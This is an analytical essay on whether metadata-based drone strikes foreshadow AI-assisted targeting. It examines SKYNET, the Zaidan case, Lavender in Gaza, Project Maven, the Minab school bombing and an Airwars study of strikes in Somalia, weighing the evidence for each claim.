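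Someone identified as a lead can also become a target. The hunts that JSOC's former drone operator described began with a selector, and the US might well have been willing to kill an al-Qaeda courier. A high score could then have become one of the "multiple threads" of intelligence that Hayden wrote about. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because neither presentation describes that process.

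Gerwitz welcomed Robbins's correction but thought the government's tolerance for killing innocent people mattered more than the software. Blaming a bad algorithm for the deaths implies that a better one would prevent them. People in the government decided how much risk to innocent lives was acceptable, and they would need to defend that decision even if the software were perfect.

### Ahmad Zaidan

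The analysts' example of a success was Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, whom many people regard as the system's most obvious mistake. His selector had the highest score among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. This is often misreported as the highest score of all. The slide shows his photograph and watch-list number, labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he "works for Al Jazeera". Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

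On one reading, the software misclassified a reporter as a courier. Zaidan travelled to dangerous places and talked to militants because that was his job. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) warned that treating such work as evidence of terrorism could deter others from doing it. Peter Bergen, who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, called Zaidan "a first class journalist" and said that by this standard any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect. The presentation contains no evidence that Zaidan belonged to al-Qaeda.

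On the other reading, the software worked as the analysts intended. Zaidan did receive messages from bin Laden. A man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette in 2002, and somebody left another tape at his office gate in 2004. In letters that US forces later captured, bin Laden discussed Zaidan's plans for a documentary and worried that somebody might hide a tracking chip in visiting journalists' belongings, especially Zaidan's. An agency looking for al-Qaeda's couriers could learn a lot by watching who contacted him, whatever his own loyalties, but targeting him to be killed would have been indefensible.

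Both readings can be true, since phone metadata can show that a man moves among militants without showing why. Zaidan already had a watch-list number, so the suspicion probably did not start with the software. emptywheel also says that the system had re-identified an existing surveillance target, but considers him lucky that it had not killed him. Zaidan was still running the Islamabad bureau in 2015, three years after the date on the slide. His survival fits Robbins's view that a high score marked someone to watch, but one case cannot establish it. Zaidan objected to being watched, and told The Intercept (2015) that to monitor and bug journalists was "absolutely immoral and unethical".

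In 2017 Zaidan sued the US government together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five aerial attacks in Syria in three months. Both believed they were on the "Kill List", which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* describes as the colloquial name for the people officials have approved for killing or capture. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Zaidan argued that SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist and that he must therefore be on the list. In June 2018 the judge found this too speculative and dismissed his claims for lack of standing, meaning that he had not shown an injury the court could consider. The judge did not decide whether he was on the list or how the government used SKYNET.

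The judge let some of Kareem's claims continue because his five near misses were stronger evidence than a slide, but those claims failed too. The government invoked the state secrets privilege to withhold the information he needed to support them, and the judge dismissed the case (Ahl, 2019, *D.C. District Court Dismisses Journalist’s Drone Lawsuit*). In 2021, an appeals court ruled that he had also lacked standing (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*).

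### The missing record

The documents show that by 2012 the NSA had built software to suggest which Pakistani phones might belong to couriers, but had not tested it enough to know how often it was wrong. They do not show that the software chose anyone to kill, and they do not support the claim that it killed thousands. They also do not rule out that one of its scores contributed to a strike. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results.

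To determine whether SKYNET chose people to kill, an investigator would need the NSA's dated list of the selectors it flagged and the CIA and military files recording the reasons for each strike. Finding a selector in both would not prove that SKYNET chose the target, because the software also flagged people the NSA already suspected, such as Zaidan. The investigator would also have to find out whether the score came before the other evidence, and whether anyone would have looked for that evidence without the score. A congressional committee or an inspector general could request these records without making them public.

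## Whether the remark foreshadows AI-assisted targeting

Hayden's sentence mentions neither algorithms nor artificial intelligence, but others soon made the connection. In June 2015 the geographer Derek Gregory quoted it on his blog, Geographical Imaginations, while explaining how phone intercepts and drone video lead to a "physical kill", and then immediately discussed the military's reliance on algorithms. Eight months later, *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* linked the sentence to machine learning.

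E-International Relations' *Death by Data*, a book chapter on drone strikes in Yemen, infers from Hayden's remark that the United States probably used "some form of algorithm" to kill people, though it concedes that nobody outside knows whether SKYNET ever led to a strike. The inference doesn't follow, because metadata can be used to kill people without software deciding who is suspicious. An analyst uses metadata when he looks up a suspect's callers, and so does an aircraft that homes in on the suspect's SIM card. Almost anything done on a computer involves some form of algorithm, and if the phrase means only that, it doesn't show who picks the targets.

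Fitzgerald's academic article *Death by Data* (2025) uses the remark as an epigraph, next to an Israeli analyst's comparison of AI targeting to a factory. Fitzgerald argues that American phone tracking and Israel's bombing of Gaza are part of the same development, in which companies and states turn more and more of life into data and act on what they predict from it.

Others see a break, including Ben Daniel (2026), who argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that software now supplies targets faster than the old procedures could, and that this changes what an army can do. Baker (2026), in the Guardian essay *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, objects to the whole argument about AI because it gives the people who made the decisions "a place to hide". Choosing between these views requires knowing what data goes into each system, whether it finds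 people already chosen as targets or proposes new ones, and how closely people check the results.

### A strike in Yemen

Cori Crider, a lawyer and former director of the human rights group Reprieve, made the strongest claim for continuity between metadata-based strikes and AI-assisted targeting, though she did not quote Hayden. Her 2018 Jordan Times article, *Killer algorithms*, describes an American strike that killed two relatives of Faisal bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni engineer who had come to her for help. She wrote that a human fired the missiles "but almost certainly did so on the software's recommendation".

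The strike took place on 29 August 2012 in the village of Khashamir. Three young men arrived and asked to see Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had denounced al-Qaeda in a sermon days before. He took his relative Waleed, a policeman, for protection and met them in the open outside the mosque. A drone killed all five within minutes.

Crider reasoned that the United States attacks people whose names it does not know, that it had few informants in Yemen and relied on intercepted signals, and that AI sorted those signals and raised "red flags". The first two steps have good support, but she cites no document for the third. The NSA's SKYNET slides date from the same summer, but they describe an experiment on Pakistani phones.

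Even if the NSA used such software in Yemen, the software may have had nothing to do with this strike. The Intercept's *Secret Details of Drone Strike Revealed* (2015) describes a top-secret American report, written two days after the strike, which noted that "possible bystanders" had died alongside al-Qaeda militants. This suggests that the Americans were following the three visitors, and that Salem and Waleed died because they were standing nearby. The Americans might have been following the visitors because of a known phone number, a tip or a software score, and nobody in the village could have known which. So Crider's explanation is possible, but "almost certainly" is much too strong. She makes a better general point, which is that data can mislead people into killing the wrong person even when a human makes the final decision.

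Fitzgerald has firmer evidence for that point in the case of Daniel Hale, an intelligence analyst who helped find drone targets in Afghanistan in 2013 and later went to prison for leaking documents. One leaked report showed that nearly 90 per cent of the people killed in one five-month period were not the intended targets, though this figure does not establish how many were civilians. The leaker told The Intercept that analysts often attributed selectors to the wrong people, and might learn months later that the phone they had been following belonged to the target's mother. Software trained on phone records filed under the wrong names can learn the wrong patterns.

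### Lavender

Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023, is the clearest reported case of software that learns from data and proposes people to kill. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of his report, the army trained the software on photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections to recognise members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point.

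Human Rights Watch (2024), which assessed four of the army's digital tools, similarly describes Lavender as rating people by their "suspected affiliation" with armed groups to label them as military targets. Affiliation can include people who do not fight. The training data reportedly included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to classify rescuers as militants.

The design is close to SKYNET's, but people used the results differently. According to an extract from Abraham's report published by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why the system had listed someone. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to confirm the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

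The army reportedly knew that Lavender made errors in about 10 per cent of cases, a figure The Conversation also gives. If that means one in ten of the people it marked were marked wrongly, the longest list included about 3,700 people by mistake. SKYNET would probably have had a much higher error rate by this measure, partly because couriers were much rarer in Pakistan than militants are in Gaza. But Lavender was probably much more dangerous, because a false match in Gaza could lead to a bombing after 20 seconds of checking.

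The Israeli army disputes this picture. In 2024 it said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In 2026 it responded to *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, with a document accusing the filmmakers of giving a "distorted, misleading and disingenuous picture" of its targeting (quoted in Kampmark, *The language of extermination*, 2026). The film uses testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence staff, according to *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (Tech Times UK, 2026). Testimony from so many witnesses is hard to dismiss, but the film also draws on earlier investigative reporting, so it is only partly independent of that reporting.

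The best evidence for the scoring comes from the army itself. In a New York Review of Books essay that Your Democracy reposted in July 2026, Sophia Goodfriend describes a talk by "Colonel Yoav", head of data science and AI in the army's signals intelligence unit. One of his slides was about "finding new terrorists". He said that when the unit knew only some members of a group, its software could find the rest, and that in May 2021 it had produced 200 targets, which would once have taken almost a year. The talk confirms that the army used software to nominate people it did not already suspect, but the only evidence for the 20-second checks is still the officers' word.

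Goodfriend also traces Lavender to a system the Israeli army built in the mid-2010s to predict attacks by Palestinians acting alone. It learned from the phone records and social media accounts of known attackers, scored people from one to ten, and marked those with high scores for surveillance or arrest. So Lavender does seem to have developed partly from the use of phone metadata, but that metadata came from Israel's own surveillance of Palestinians, and the strikes Hayden was describing may have had no influence on Lavender.

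### Whether scale makes a difference

Ben Daniel's case for a break begins with a shortage of approved targets. According to a later Israeli press account, the chief of staff told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023, after 35 days, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. By comparison, the US government counted 473 counterterrorism strikes outside its main war zones in seven years.

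This is a strong argument that volume matters, because officers cannot investigate thousands of names as they would one. But the army has not disclosed how many of the 15,000 targets came from AI, and it changed its rules at the same time. Goodfriend lists a higher limit on civilian deaths per strike, attacks at night when targets were at home with their families, and the decision to treat money changers and lookouts as valid targets. Any of these changes would have raised the death toll even if the software had stayed the same.

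Ben Daniel accepts that the intention to kill on this scale came first, and argues that AI supplied the means and helped make each strike look legally defensible. The claim about legal defensibility is more convincing. In the same press account, Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. An air force can do that without a list of names, but without one it would have had much more trouble getting thousands of separate strikes past its own procedures.

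*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a reasonable case that such software should reduce unintended casualties if it is reliable, because it can sift far more intelligence than a person could. An army could use the time saved to examine each name more closely, but according to the officers, the Israeli army used it to approve more names.

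### Project Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI targeting programme, began with drone video. When it was set up in April 2017, a single drone mission could produce hundreds of hours of footage, and one of the generals in charge said analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks. Google took the contract to build software to analyse the footage, but gave it up after more than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir, a data analytics company, took over in 2019.

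Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines drone video with satellite images and signals intelligence, so it can receive phone data. Baker pieced together how it works from product demonstrations and training material. Machine-learning software detects objects and gives each identification a confidence score. An analyst turns a detection into a possible target with three clicks, and the target then moves through the stages of approval on screen. The system ranks the available aircraft and weapons, and an officer chooses among them. Since late 2024, analysts have been able to use Anthropic's Claude, a language model, to search and summarise reports in plain English, but Claude does not detect targets.

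During exercises, 20 soldiers with Maven handled as much targeting work as about 2,000 people had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the goal was 1,000 decisions an hour, which gives each of the 20 soldiers 72 seconds per decision. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons in the war that began in February 2026.

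*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an earlier case in which the software found something people had missed. In October 2019, while US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle nearby and the ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. If Barakat was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander made a fatal mistake in believing it was hostile.

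The table compares these systems with the earlier American practices.

| Practice | Data | Known or new target | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone geolocation | Signals from a phone or SIM card | Finds a known person | Two sources required, often both from the NSA; sometimes a voice check |
| Signature strikes | Drone video and other intelligence; the share of phone data is unknown | People select unnamed targets | Often long surveillance; standards varied |
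| SKYNET | Phone metadata | Software proposes new suspects | An analyst was to review results; what followed is unknown |
| Lavender | Phone data, photos, social connections | Software proposes new people | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account |
| Maven | Drone video at first; now also satellite images and signals intelligence | Software detects objects and also processes targets that people have chosen | An officer approves; time per target in Iran is not public |

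Hayden's remark best fits phone geolocation, in which the machine is not used to decide who the enemy is. Lavender is therefore hard to trace directly to his remark, and much easier to trace to SKYNET. Fitzgerald stresses continuity but makes the same distinction. He contrasts a wartime design for an anti-aircraft gun, which would predict where a known aircraft was going, with systems that generate "entirely new targets".

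He and Baker also trace both phone-data strikes and AI targeting to a program that began well before mobile phones. In the late 1960s the United States scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh trail, the jungle supply route to South Vietnam, and used computers to predict where convoys would be so that aircraft could bomb them. The sensors could not distinguish a truck from an ox cart. The CIA found that the air force claimed to have hit more trucks in one year than were thought to exist in all of North Vietnam. Strikes based on phone data were therefore a fairly late forerunner of AI targeting, if they were one at all.

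### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, American forces bombed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren, while Klare reports more than 170 and Baker between 175 and 180. By mid-July the Pentagon had issued no official statement.

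Within days, people were asking whether Claude had chosen the school. Baker thinks this was the wrong question. He cites a CNN report that a military intelligence database still listed the building as a military facility. Satellite images show that by 2016 at the latest it had been separated from the Revolutionary Guard compound next door and turned into a school. "People failed to update a database", he writes. US officials also thought AI was probably not to blame, according to New York Times reporting mentioned on Science Friday. Officials who depended on Maven had a motive to say so, but the outdated record is enough to explain the strike even if the software made no mistake. Maven could still have moved the building up the list, and the Pentagon has not published the target's file.

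On this evidence, Minab has little to do with Hayden's remark. The error was an outdated entry about a building. Metadata could hardly have caused it, though phone data might have exposed it if anyone had checked whose phones were there.

Baker does blame speed, arguing that although the school was on Google Maps, nobody was going to look at 1,000 decisions an hour. But that figure was a goal from an exercise, and he also reports that American forces struck 6,000 targets in two weeks, an average of about 18 an hour. The first day was presumably much busier, but the building had been on a target list for years, and somebody could have searched for it at any time before the war. The missing check therefore looks more like neglect than an unavoidable result of the software's pace, which fits Baker's main argument better than his point about speed.

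Hayden's own best precedent is a mistake made without AI or much time pressure. During the Kosovo war of 1999, the CIA proposed only one target, a Yugoslav supply office, but NATO bombed the Chinese embassy instead, killing three journalists. The State Department knew the embassy had moved, but the military's database was out of date, and each review relied on the one before. An analyst phoned headquarters with doubts on the night of the bombing.

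Baker's argument is less complete when applied to Gaza. If the officers' accounts are right, Lavender's errors helped determine who died, so the software's quality mattered. But people decided that a 10 per cent error rate was acceptable and that 20 seconds was long enough to review a target, and they could have decided otherwise with the same software.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, tried to measure Maven's effect in a study it published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. According to Manson, Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after that date. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25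 to 79.

Most of that threefold rise came from the number of strikes, which grew by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from roughly one in seven (about nine strikes) to more than one in five (just over thirty). With so few cases, the change in that share could easily be due to chance.

The number of deaths is also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts locally reported deaths when Airwars considers the reporting fair or US forces have confirmed them. Its total since 2007 is 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces admit to five. A consistent undercount or overcount would matter less when comparing the two periods, provided that local reporting was equally good in both.

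The harder problem is that the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, as The Intercept (2020) reported, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would die. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could explain both the increase in strikes and the greater harm per strike. The study acknowledges them and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate Maven's effects from those of the looser rules.

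Maven could still have contributed, since it was meant to find more targets faster. Manson reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, though they may have done better in Somalia, where much of their training footage came from. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians. The study found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the study's design could not have detected a modest reduction.

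A fairer test would start in April 2017, when the looser rules were already in force, and compare the months before Maven arrived with the months after. But the period before Maven would include only about eight months of strikes, probably too few to support a conclusion. The Pentagon could run a much better test because it knows which strikes Maven contributed to and could compare them with strikes carried out without Maven under the same rules.
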